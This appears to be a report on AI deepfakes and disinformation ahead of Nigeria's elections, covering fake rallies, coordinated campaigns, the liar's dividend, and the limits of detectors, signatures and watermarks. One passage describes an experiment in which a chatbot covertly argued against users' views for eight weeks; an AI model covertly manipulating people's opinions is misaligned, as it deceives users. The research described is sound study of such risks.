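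In November, Facebook users shared a video of a large gathering as an ADC rally for Atiku in the south-west. The event was a concert in Ibadan by supporters of Seyi Makinde, the presidential candidate of the Allied Peoples' Movement (APM), according to Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026). A man on stage kept shouting "APM", and footage from another angle showed people in Makinde T-shirts. A reverse image search also led to earlier copies of the video.

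The evidence for AI-made crowds is weaker. The better example involves Wadada, before he became the APC's candidate in Nasarawa. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI-generated campaign photos of Wadada stir controversy in Nasarawa* reports that pictures of a huge crowd at his homecoming in Keffi circulated alongside pictures of a smaller crowd, which people said were the originals. If those are the originals, someone enlarged the crowd, but the comparison doesn't prove that his campaign did.

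Tinubu's rally in Plateau State on 14 November 2026 led to a similar dispute. The next day, his media aide Dada Olusegun posted a picture of a vast crowd, and X users called it AI-generated and replied with photographs and videos of empty seats. allAfrica could not reach Olusegun for comment (*Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally*, 2026). *Atiku Lampoons Tinubu Over Alleged AI Enhanced Rally Photo* (Idakwo, 2026) reported that Atiku mocked Tinubu over the picture on 16 November. No fact-checker appears to have ruled on it. The replies cast doubt on the picture but do not show how it was made, since the empty seats could have been in another part of the stadium or recorded at a different time.

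An earlier episode made the accusation easier to believe. In January 2026, Tinubu and his aides posted an image of him with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, alongside news of a private lunch in Paris. X users flagged the image as AI-generated, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Shares Ai-Generated Image of Tinubu-Kagame Paris Meeting* (2026).

Obi had a comparable problem when he shared a photograph from a roundtable at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and critics said he had faked his attendance. Dubawa's *Claim Peter Obi faked images of ECFR roundtable attendance, misleading* confirmed that he was there, but one detection tool rated the image 72 percent likely to be AI and another rated it 95 percent fake. Somebody may have used AI to sharpen or retouch a genuine photograph, which gives a campaign's opponents a reason to doubt an event that happened.

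### Coordinated and foreign campaigns

Coordinated campaigns are harder to prove than single fakes, because many people may post the same thing simply because they agree. Some of the clearest Nigerian evidence of coordination dates from 2023. According to Daily Trust, CCIJ, a non-profit that organises joint investigations by journalists, identified five apparently coordinated campaigns on X. The six influencers behind them had close to a million followers in total. They and other accounts announced false results for Obi in Plateau and Anambra states.

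More than one side did this. HumAngle's *Nigeria's 2023 Elections And The Undercurrents Of Coordinated Internet Campaigns* analysed thousands of posts and found artificial hashtags that influencers, party workers and automated accounts had promoted against rival candidates. Dubawa estimated that bots made up 25 percent of Obi's followers on Twitter (now X) and 9.2 percent of Atiku's. These figures are weak evidence of who was responsible, since anyone can make bots follow a candidate.

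Officials have alleged coordination in 2026 without publishing comparable evidence. INEC did so in April over the posts attributed to Amupitan, and the presidency complained in May of "coordinated manipulation at scale" over divisive religious content, according to allAfrica (2026). *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* (Ncube, 2026) reports that police said in November they were raiding phone farms, where operators use banks of handsets to run many accounts. Seized handsets could show who controlled a set of accounts, which outside researchers can rarely establish from posts alone.

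CJID and Dubawa have done more work on foreign influence. Dubawa's *Sowing discord* traced a group of X accounts that shared one another's posts praising Russia and the military governments of the Sahel, the region north of Nigeria. The central account, whose profile gave its location as Mali, had 26,100 followers and more than 100,000 posts. It passed off a 2013 photograph of militants as evidence of a new Boko Haram attack in Abia State, and shared a deepfake of the Nigerian billionaire Aliko Dangote speaking French, which had more than 80,000 views by late November 2024.

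The investigation showed that the accounts promoted the same causes and often shared the same falsehoods, but it did not establish that the Russian government ran or paid them. One of the two accounts that posted in English belonged to someone who described himself as Nigerian.

Dubawa's *Africa Hub* makes a similar argument about a larger X account, which had over 947,000 followers in May 2025. Dubawa analysed 6,195 of its posts from the first five months of that year and flagged 36, or about 0.6 percent, as potentially misleading. The flagged posts averaged 2,835 interactions, compared with 2,246 for the rest. But many of the false claims concerned Burkina Faso's military ruler or medical cures, and activity on one account is weak evidence of a coordinated network.

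The best evidence of a foreign government's involvement comes from HumAngle's reporting on Niger, which has been under military rule since July 2023. HumAngle's *Nigeria Is Facing An Information War In Its Own Language* (2026) describes how a broadcaster with a senior post at Niger's state television toured newsrooms in northern Nigeria in 2024. She invited journalists who work in Hausa, the region's main language, to a summit in Niamey, Niger's capital. The organisers paid for food and lodging, and Niger's prime minister spoke. One Nigerian who attended concluded that the organisers wanted to recruit journalists to promote the junta.

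That December, Niger's ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, alleged in a Hausa broadcast that France had paid Nigeria to host a military base from which to destabilise his country. Nigeria's national security adviser denied it, but half of the people HumAngle surveyed in Kano State believed Tchiani, and 20 percent rejected his claims. HumAngle did not say how many people it asked. The recruitment drive seems to have faded, since more than a year later the WhatsApp group formed after the summit had gone quiet. All of this relied on a shared language and existing distrust of Nigeria's leaders, and did not require AI.

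Some foreign campaigns about Nigeria target people other than Nigerian voters. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, identified 2,627 fake profiles that pushed stories of religious persecution in Nigeria in November 2025 to persuade Trump and other US politicians to intervene. A deepfake of Trump announcing changes to immigration rules for Nigerians had 871,000 views on X. Dubawa treats such videos as a sign of foreign interference, but a Nigerian with a free video generator could have made this one just as easily.

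## What harm can election fakes do?

A fake can change how people vote, mislead them about when or how to vote, set off violence, or make them doubt a genuine result. Much of the research on these harms comes from experiments on Americans, so many conclusions about Nigeria are inferences. But there is direct evidence of a related problem in Nigeria, where politicians have dismissed genuine recordings as AI-made.

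### Changed votes

A deepfake can lower support for a politician even among viewers who suspect it is fake, according to a study in *Communication Research*. The study, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, also found that standard fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Asking viewers whether a clip looks real is therefore a poor measure of its harm, as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler argue in *Beyond Credibility*. Their experiment with 802 people compared a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a video in a false context, and measured false beliefs and opinions of the politician as well as credibility.

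Labels can still help people remember what is true. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested videos in which Joe Biden seemed to say, for instance, that he had picked Kamala Harris to win Black votes. Labels helped people separate invented statements from real ones, particularly if they disliked him. A labeled fake could still do lasting damage to a reputation, because a voter may remember that Tinubu never said something and yet like him a little less after watching him appear to say it.

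Two 2026 studies of AI persuasion tested conversation, not deepfakes. One of them, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, but a 12-second clip is the same for everyone who sees it.

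Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The experiment tested views on a policy, so neither figure measures how many people would abandon a presidential candidate.

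A fake would need a large effect to decide a presidential election like the last one, in which about 1.8 million votes separated Tinubu from Atiku. If a fake had persuaded 1% of the 25 million voters to switch from Tinubu to Atiku, the gap would have narrowed by only about half a million. A smaller effect could still decide a close Senate race, or whether a candidate reaches a quarter of the vote in a given state.

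*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) set out to explain why the deepfakes people had warned about for years did not materialise in that election, which took place before cheap, convincing generators were available. Akintunde Babatunde, CJID's executive director, argues in *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media* (2026) that Nigeria has lived with propaganda for decades, but that AI lets people produce convincing material more cheaply and spread it further. Nobody appears to have shown that a deepfake changed the result of a Nigerian election.

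### Wrong information about voting

A fake can also reduce a candidate's vote without changing anyone's opinion. In January 2024, potential voters in New Hampshire's presidential primary received a phone call that used a clone of Biden's voice to tell them to save their votes for November. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) treats the call as interference in the primary. The case shows that someone will try this tactic, but it doesn't show that the tactic stops many people from voting.

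INEC fears something similar. The threats it listed in Enugu included forged letters announcing a postponement. Nigerians would have good reason to believe such a letter, because in 2019 INEC postponed the presidential election by a week, only hours before polling units were due to open.

A forger would not need AI to keep people from voting, since an edited letterhead or a text message might be enough. The lie would only have to last until the polls close, because anyone who stays home over a forged letter cannot vote the next morning, whereas voters can learn that a story about a candidate is false before they vote. A forger could also send the message only to areas where one candidate is strong. For now, this is a plausible danger in Nigeria, with no measured effect on turnout.

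### Violence

Nobody appears to have traced a killing in Nigeria to an election deepfake. People fear one mainly because elections there are already violent. Shortly before the Osun vote in August 2026, 12 APC members were reportedly killed within 24 hours in Ilesa (Salaam, 2026, *Osun 2026*). A cloned voice blaming a particular family for those deaths would have reached people who were already angry and had little time to check it.

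The best-known African case of a deepfake scare leading to violence involved a genuine video. Ali Bongo, Gabon's president, had not appeared in public for several months when a video of him came out around the start of 2019. Some people believed it was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup that January. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* describes the video as the trigger, while Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, say only that the deepfake allegation helped to spur the coup attempt. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Bongo's long absence had already given people reason to doubt that he could govern.

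### Loss of trust in genuine results

Amupitan told the editors in Enugu that the "primary danger" of synthetic disinformation was the destruction of public trust, more than belief in any specific falsehood, according to the newspaper The Sun. Nigerians could lose confidence even in genuine results, and INEC might then declare the right winner without convincing the losing side.

In a Deutsche Welle report that allAfrica republished, Babatunde said the "deeper danger" was that people would doubt authentic information simply because they knew convincing fakes were possible. He added that people can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated.

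Amupitan worries that voters will wrongly disbelieve INEC. Babatunde's argument also applies to anyone who wants to escape blame, including INEC's own staff. If a genuine video showed a collation officer altering a figure, the officer could call it a deepfake, and a commission worried about forgeries might accept that claim too readily.

It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to distrust so far. Confidence in INEC was low before the 2023 election, and the failure of the results portal that year gave Nigerians a strong reason for suspicion unrelated to deepfakes. A fake declaration in January could worsen this distrust, but removing every fake would not restore confidence in the commission.

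### How the liar's dividend works

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. The American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term. Suppose a politician is recorded offering a bribe and says the genuine recording is a deepfake. Listeners know that AI can imitate his voice, and few of them can test the file. Some now think the recording is less likely to be real, or feel too unsure to hold it against him, so he keeps support he would otherwise have lost.

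*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a probability. Take a recording that has no digital signature showing where it came from, and that a detector has passed as genuine. The liar's dividend, D, is the chance that it is fake all the same:

$$D=\frac{F}{F+G}$$

F is the share of all recordings that are fakes the detector misses. If a share π of all recordings are fake and the detector catches a share s of the fakes, then F = π(1 − s). G is the share of all recordings that are genuine, unsigned and passed by the detector. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings, and a share c of genuine recordings carry a signature, then G = (1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − π).

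Suppose nobody signs recordings, and a detector catches 80 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine recordings. If 10 of every 100 recordings are fake, 81 genuine recordings and 2 fakes will pass the detector. If a politician then claims that a recording that passed is fake, someone who knows these figures would give the claim about a 2 percent chance of being true. If 50 of every 100 are fake, 45 genuine recordings and 10 fakes will pass, and that chance rises to about 18 percent.

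Politicians can more easily disown a genuine recording when voters believe fakes are common. Only one of the 22 claims that fact-checkers examined in Osun showed any sign of AI, but a voter who has heard months of warnings may assume a much higher share. INEC's warnings could therefore help politicians deny real evidence, unless the commission also explains how often suspected deepfakes turn out to be genuine recordings.

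Signatures would help people who used them but could hurt everyone else. In the first example, if nine in ten genuine recordings carried a signature, the doubt about an unsigned one would rise from 2 percent to about 20 percent. A Nigerian who filmed ballot-stuffing on a cheap phone without a signing feature would then find it harder to convince people.

### What the experiments found

The formula assumes that people weigh evidence without favouring a party. Schiff and colleagues tested how people actually respond by running five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each person read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the researchers then compared silence from the politician with a made-up statement in which the politician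 called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

| How people saw the scandal | Effect of stressing uncertainty | Effect of blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | Support rose by 0.17 | Support rose by 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant change | No significant change |
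| Video, November 2022 | No significant change | Support rose by 0.14 |

The figures are in standard deviations, which measure a change against the normal spread of people's answers. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read the story with no response from the politician said they would not support him or her. Among people who also read the politician's false claim of misinformation, the share was between 32 and 34 percent. The tactic worked on independents and supporters of the rival party as well as the politician's own side.

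The false claims did not consistently make people disbelieve the story. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent, but the earlier experiments mostly found no reliable change. Some people may therefore have rewarded the politician for fighting back, whether or not they believed the denial.

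Politicians who claimed misinformation also won more support than those who apologized, by 0.10 standard deviations. But they did not do significantly better than those who simply denied the story without mentioning fake news, so blaming AI may help politicians little more than an ordinary lie would. A further experiment by the same team found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

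The video results are the most relevant to deepfakes but also the least settled. The positive result in 2022 came just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Familiarity with deepfakes could also explain the difference in results, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent to 8 percent between the two video experiments. Both experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) still described the earlier evidence on video as inconclusive when they designed an experiment comparing false deepfake claims with apologies.

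The closest African evidence comes from Sudan. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X. Of these, 91.4 percent expressed distrust of him and 1.9 percent expressed belief. Many users argued that AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local jargon and overlapping voices.

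In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-made recording that seemed to show Sudan's army chief orchestrating an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1 percent expressed distrust of the post and 9.4 percent expressed trust. The most common reason for distrust was dislike of the presenter, rather than recognition that the recording was made with AI.

Mohamed's sample leaves out people who read the posts without commenting, and popular comments may not represent even those who replied. Voice cloning has also improved since 2023, so jargon and overlapping voices are weaker proof now. But the Sudanese case suggests that a politician with a bad reputation can't count on blaming AI. Nigerians might react the same way, since a distrusted senator's denial is also easy to dismiss, but nobody appears to have tested this experimentally.

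### Senator Fadahunsi's "killing" remark

Nigeria's most serious recent example comes from Osun, where Francis Fadahunsi, an APC senator, spoke in Yoruba at a protest in Ilesa over the killing of party members. A video of his remarks spread days before the August 2026 vote. In the translation allAfrica carried from THISDAY, he told supporters, "whenever you see Accord members, kill them". He also said they would stop Accord members from voting. The singer Davido, a nephew of Accord's governor, Ademola Adeleke, shared the video, according to News Central's *Fadahunsi Denies Violence, Clarifies ‘Kill Accord’ Remark*.

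Fadahunsi's media office said he meant that supporters should defeat Accord with votes, not violence. The headline of THISDAY's *Fadahunsi* (2026) gives another explanation, that he had promised to retaliate if anyone killed his party's members. Police questioned him for more than two hours on 12 August. Afterwards he blamed "mischievous interpreters of the Yoruba language", Salaam reports. A magistrate also ordered the police to investigate (Abdulrasheed, 2026, *Magistrate orders police to probe senator over ‘kill Accord members’ comment*).

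CDD Fact Check's *Osun 2026* (2026) reports that he also claimed the video was AI-generated, and rates that claim false. It cites the footage of him speaking in Ilesa and a separate video in which he tried to explain the remark and did not deny appearing in the first. CDD describes no forensic test, but the verdict is convincing without one because he complained that people had mistranslated him, and so admitted that he spoke. The evidence that he blamed AI is weaker, since CDD does not quote him doing so and Salaam's account of what he told reporters after the police interview does not mention AI.

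Fadahunsi is probably the unnamed lawmaker in Deutsche Welle's report of 25 November. In it, Babatunde cited a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed the clips were manipulated. Fadahunsi's position, the remarks and the timing all fit. But he also accused interpreters of manipulating his words, so "manipulated" could refer to the translation rather than to AI.

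If he did try to claim a liar's dividend, there is little sign that it worked. The police summoned him, fact-checkers rejected the AI claim and his party lost the election. He avoided immediate arrest, but THISDAY's opinion article suggested that his membership of the ruling party might be protecting him, which would have nothing to do with doubts about the video.

### Other disputes over genuine footage

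Another senator, Adams Oshiomhole, blamed AI for a video that surfaced in January 2026 and showed him massaging a woman's feet. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) found no sign of AI, based on verification tools and expert opinions. This is a clearer example than Fadahunsi's case because the dispute was about the footage itself, not the meaning of a remark.

More recently, Tinubu's political adviser, Ibrahim Kabir Masari, claimed that AI had created videos of crowds chanting in Hausa that they did not want the president. He made the claim in an interview on 28 November, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). No fact-checker appears to have ruled on them. Recordings of the same events from other phones could help establish whether the videos are genuine.

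Opponents can also cast doubt on genuine footage to embarrass a politician. In October, opposition figures alleged that Tinubu had pre-recorded his speech at the launch of the APC's campaign council. The aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, replied that local and international media had covered the event live, according to NigerianEye's *Keyamo Dismisses Claims Tinubu’s APC Speech Was Pre-Recorded* (2026).

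An unproven accusation can also be recorded as fact. After the APC alleged that Accord supporters were sharing AI-made results in Osun, an AI-written summary appeared in the OECD's incident database under the title *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State* (2026). The summary attributes the claim to the APC, but the title states it as fact. In January, a losing party could make the same accusation about genuine result sheets. Party agents' signed copies of Form EC8A would then be better evidence than a detector's result on a photograph, if the agents had kept them and voters were willing to believe them.

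## How can a deepfake or cloned voice be detected, and how reliable is the answer?

To check whether a recording is AI-made, someone can run it through detection software, look for a signed record of where the file came from or a watermark added by the AI tool that made it, or investigate it as a reporter would. Software gives an answer in seconds, but it makes far more mistakes on material from the internet than in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well it works on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. Finding the original recording is much more convincing, but it can take days, and sometimes no original exists. INEC has not said which of these methods its AI Division uses.

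### How detection software works

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort recordings into genuine and synthetic. Developers train the program on thousands of examples of each until it can tell them apart. With a cloned voice, it may pick up faint distortions left by the speech generator. With a video, it may respond to the way lips, skin or background change between frames. The program finds these patterns itself, so its developers often can't say which of them led to a particular result. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) points out that this is a problem when a recording is used as evidence, because someone then has to explain why it is fake.

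Detection software usually gives a recording a score for how suspicious it is, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the recording is called fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

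A detection score does not show who made a recording or whether the words in it are true. It can also correctly indicate that a recording contains no synthetic voice even though the recording is forged. This is possible when someone rearranges words from a politician's real speeches, as may have happened with the Atiku recording in 2023, or when a skilled mimic imitates the politician.

The same audio deepfake detector can make errors on less than 1 percent of one dataset and about twenty times as often on another, according to Dar and Ross (2026) in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*. They argue that this is partly because particular speakers in the training data are linked with genuine or synthetic speech, so the detector partly learns to recognise people. Such a detector could do badly on unfamiliar voices, and few developers are likely to have trained one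 on the voices of Nigeria's resident electoral commissioners.

### Tests on material from the internet

In 2024, the non-profit TrueMedia.org let journalists, and later the public, submit media they suspected was AI-made. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images taken from these submissions and from posts on X. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages, although almost 79 percent was in English.

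| Medium | Best free detector, AUC in its original tests | Same detector, AUC on the 2024 material | Best commercial detector, accuracy on the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

The free detectors had looked almost perfect in the laboratory but did little better than chance here. The commercial products were much better, though none reached 90 percent accuracy. Of the images that the best image detector labelled fake, 99 percent were fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. An election commission might prefer that balance because it would rarely denounce a genuine picture.

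The test behind these figures was probably harder than a random sample of posts, because people tended to submit material they found hard to judge. The audio result may be inflated, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. They estimated that trained human analysts would be at least 90 percent accurate, but they based this on how often analysts agreed with each other, and analysts can agree and still be wrong.

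Hiya, whose software Dubawa used on the fake Tinubu voice notes, was one of the seven companies in the study. The researchers' contracts barred them from revealing which company got which result, so a Nigerian fact-checker can't use the study to judge how far to trust Hiya's scores. The researchers tested the versions available in December 2024, and the companies may have improved them since.

Chandra and colleagues also retrained the free detectors on 60 percent of the new material and tested them on the rest. The best then reached 75 percent accuracy on video and 86 percent on audio, close to the commercial products. The training examples therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a collection of Nigerian fakes and genuine recordings might help INEC more than a more expensive product.

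AI generators have also improved since 2024. *DF26* (2026) used seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, to assemble fake videos of public speaking, the kind of scene a forger would need for a false declaration by Amupitan. The researchers built the collection because modern detectors have strong reported results on older datasets but often fail on videos from generators they were not trained on. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS, criticized most existing tests for the same reason and offered a new set of more than 50,000 items.

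Rankings on public tests are also a poor guide to which detector INEC should buy. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) ranked detectors on fake footage of crises and compared the result with their ranking on an existing public test. The correlation was 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The comparison covered only six detectors, so the exact figure is uncertain.

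For audio, the most detailed recent results come from an international competition. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed fakes and false alarms lower the score. The strongest standard detector scored 99.7 on speech similar to its training examples, but 76.7 on new generators and more varied recordings. The winning entry scored 90.7 on the same harder test. Contestants could train only on data the organisers supplied, so a company with more training data might do better.

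The competition also showed that a detector with a respectable overall score can have a serious fault. On one set of genuine recordings, the five leading entries wrongly rejected between 20 and 83 percent. The entry that rejected 83 percent still finished fifth, partly because it was good at catching fakes. If INEC had used that detector on similar recordings, it would have labelled about five in six genuine voices as fake.

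An earlier contest showed a similar pattern. In Wang, Delgado and colleagues' *ASVspoof 5* (2024), new attacks badly weakened the standard detectors, but the contestants' systems did much better. Detection is improving, but the gains go to systems built for the conditions they will face. A newsroom also needs more than accuracy. *TRIED*, a 2025 framework by anlen and Wojciak for WITNESS, proposes judging detectors by their real-world impact, including whether people can understand the result, get access to the tool and use it in their own setting. They found that current tools often fall short on these points, especially outside wealthy Western countries.

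### Voice notes and compression

WhatsApp compresses voice notes with the Opus format, which discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. This may also remove some of the traces a detector relies on. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that Opus impaired detectors even at 256 kilobits per second, a very high setting for speech. The recordings still sounded good to people, so a listener could not have heard that the detectors had become less reliable.

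Compression can cause false alarms as well as missed fakes. Some newer compression systems use neural networks to rebuild the sound, much as a speech generator does. Developers sometimes pass real speech through these systems and train detectors to treat the result as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that such a detector may flag a genuine voice message because compression left similar marks. It describes the effect of conventional formats such as Opus as moderate and the effect of neural systems as more severe.

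Software that cleans up speech can also lead detectors to mistake genuine recordings for fakes. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82 percent of digitally enhanced genuine recordings as fake. A Nigerian journalist who cleaned up a noisy recording from a polling unit could make it look synthetic, so she should keep the untouched file and test that one.

Detection can still work on compressed audio. The system in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), designed for poor phone and internet connections, had an equal error rate of 0.29 percent on audio compressed with Opus. The developers tested their own system under simulated conditions, so the result would need repeating on real voice notes. But it suggests that INEC could usefully ask any company offering it a detector how much of the training audio had been through a messaging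 app.

### Nigerian accents and languages

Deepfake speech detectors have had little training on Nigerian speech. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets and found that 25 (64 percent) covered a single language, usually English or Chinese. None of the datasets labelled speakers' accents, so a developer couldn't use them to calculate an error rate for Nigerian-accented English, even if they included some Nigerian voices.

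*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) argues that detection could become more robust by drawing on phonetics, the study of speech sounds, including how accents and dialects vary. The direct evidence on how accents affect detectors is mixed. Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, recorded 50 Indian speakers of English because existing collections lacked diverse accents, and found their dataset harder for detectors than a well-known set of recordings from the internet. But the detector in *AUDDT* was 96 percent accurate on one set of accented speech, compared with an average of about 71 percent across speech datasets. None of these results can be applied to Nigeria with confidence.

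Synthetic Nigerian accents already exist. *Accent-Aware Text-to-Speech for Nigerian English* describes a speech generator trained on volunteers from the Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa ethnic groups. Its developers built it because voice technology often fails to represent African accents. Listeners therefore can't assume that a fake recording of a politician will have an American accent. The same technology could also produce the fake recordings needed to test detectors on Nigerian speech.

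The nearest test for African languages is in Swahili, an East African language only distantly related to Yoruba and Igbo and unrelated to Hausa. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, ran 11 free detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, of which Swahili was the only African one. Depending on the detector, between 0.2 and 99.6 percent of the Swahili fakes were caught, and five detectors caught fewer than one in ten.

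The detector may have caught 99.6 percent of the Swahili fakes because it tends to label recordings fake, whether or not they are. The researchers set each detector's cut-off using other datasets, and at that setting this one had wrongly flagged about 41 percent of genuine recordings. The test included no genuine Swahili speech, so it can't show whether the same tendency explains the Swahili result.

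It also does not show that detectors are worse at Swahili than at English. Seven of the 11 caught a larger share of the English fakes, but the English fakes came from four speech generators and the Swahili ones from just one, so language may not explain the difference. Xie and colleagues tested speech in 94 languages and found only a weak link between the amount of training material in a language and the results. The five leading entries averaged 81.7 in languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8 in those with at least 1,000. The winner did almost as well in the languages with fewer clips. Xie and colleagues did not publish scores for individual languages.

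There is no published error rate for a detector on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Pidgin. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), a newer test, used audio that had been through realistic media processing, which a test of voice notes needs, but only in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. A Nigerian test would also have to include people who switch between English and another language in the same sentence.

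Such a test looks feasible because large collections of genuine Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo speech already exist. Pidgin has less, but Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* contains 15 hours from 57 speakers. INEC or a university could add synthetic speech in each language, send all the recordings through WhatsApp, and count how often a detector mistakes real speech for fake and fake speech for real. Until someone does this, the reliability of a detector's score on a Hausa voice note is unknown.

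### What a flag means when fakes are rare

Even if a detector's error rates are known and fairly low, most of the clips it flags can be real when it scans many clips and few are fake. INEC's planned disinformation platform could face this problem.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 200 are synthetic. The detector catches 90 percent of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones.

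| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine clips | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All clips | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged clips, 180, or 27 percent, are synthetic. If INEC publicly called all 670 fake, it would be wrong 490 times. False alarms outnumber correct detections because real clips are so much more common than synthetic ones that 5 percent of the real clips is more than 90 percent of the synthetic ones.

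With the symbols from the liar's dividend formula (π for the share of fakes, s for the share of them caught, f for the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged), the chance that a flagged clip is fake is:

$$P=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

If INEC runs the same detector only on clips that fact-checkers already have reason to doubt, and half of those are synthetic, the probability that a flagged clip is synthetic rises from 27 percent to about 95 percent. Detectors are therefore much more useful for checking suspicious clips than for scanning everything people post.

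The result also depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags genuine recordings. On the hardest set of genuine recordings in the *AT-ADD* competition, the lowest false-alarm rate among the five leading entries was 20 percent. At that rate, the detector in the first example would flag 2,140 clips, and only 8 percent of them would be synthetic.

Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Xie and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best entries and got a score of 89.9, slightly below the winner's score alone. Two detectors may agree because they share a weakness, especially if their developers trained them on the same public datasets.

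A flag is a good reason for INEC to have someone examine a clip, but it is too unreliable to support a public statement. Unflagged clips also need care because, although only 20 of the 9,330 are synthetic, any of those 20 could reach a very large audience.

INEC would often not need a detector. If a video shows Amupitan declaring a winner before collation has finished, the commission knows whether he has done so. It can say that he has made no declaration and show which states have reported, without first proving how someone made the video. It would need to address that only if the dispute were about the recording itself.

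### Signed records of a file's origin

Another approach is to prove where genuine material came from. The main standard for this was developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches to the file a record that can include the device or software used, the time and any later edits.

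The record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The device or publisher then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes the picture afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and the check fails.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that a caption is accurate or that the signer is honest. A missing record proves even less, since many phones can't create records and social media and messaging apps often remove them. Almost any video that reaches a Nigerian voter through WhatsApp is likely to arrive without a record, whether it is genuine or not.

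INEC could still sign its own videos and notices. A newsroom that received an announcement of a postponement could then check for INEC's signature before broadcasting it. This would work best if INEC had told editors beforehand that it signed everything, because otherwise a missing signature would not be suspicious. Ordinary voters would probably find it easier to check INEC's website.

### Watermarks from AI companies

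Some AI companies mark what their generators produce. Google's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image or video, or to the sound of a recording. People can't notice them, but Google's software can look for them. Because the mark is in the content, it can survive some changes that would remove a record attached to the file.

If SynthID finds its mark, that is strong evidence that a Google tool made or altered at least part of the file. The event shown may still be real, because someone might have used an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph, as may have happened with Obi's picture from the European Council on Foreign Relations. If SynthID finds no mark, the file could be genuine, or it could come from one of the many generators that do not use SynthID. A cloned voice made with another company's product would normally pass a SynthID check.

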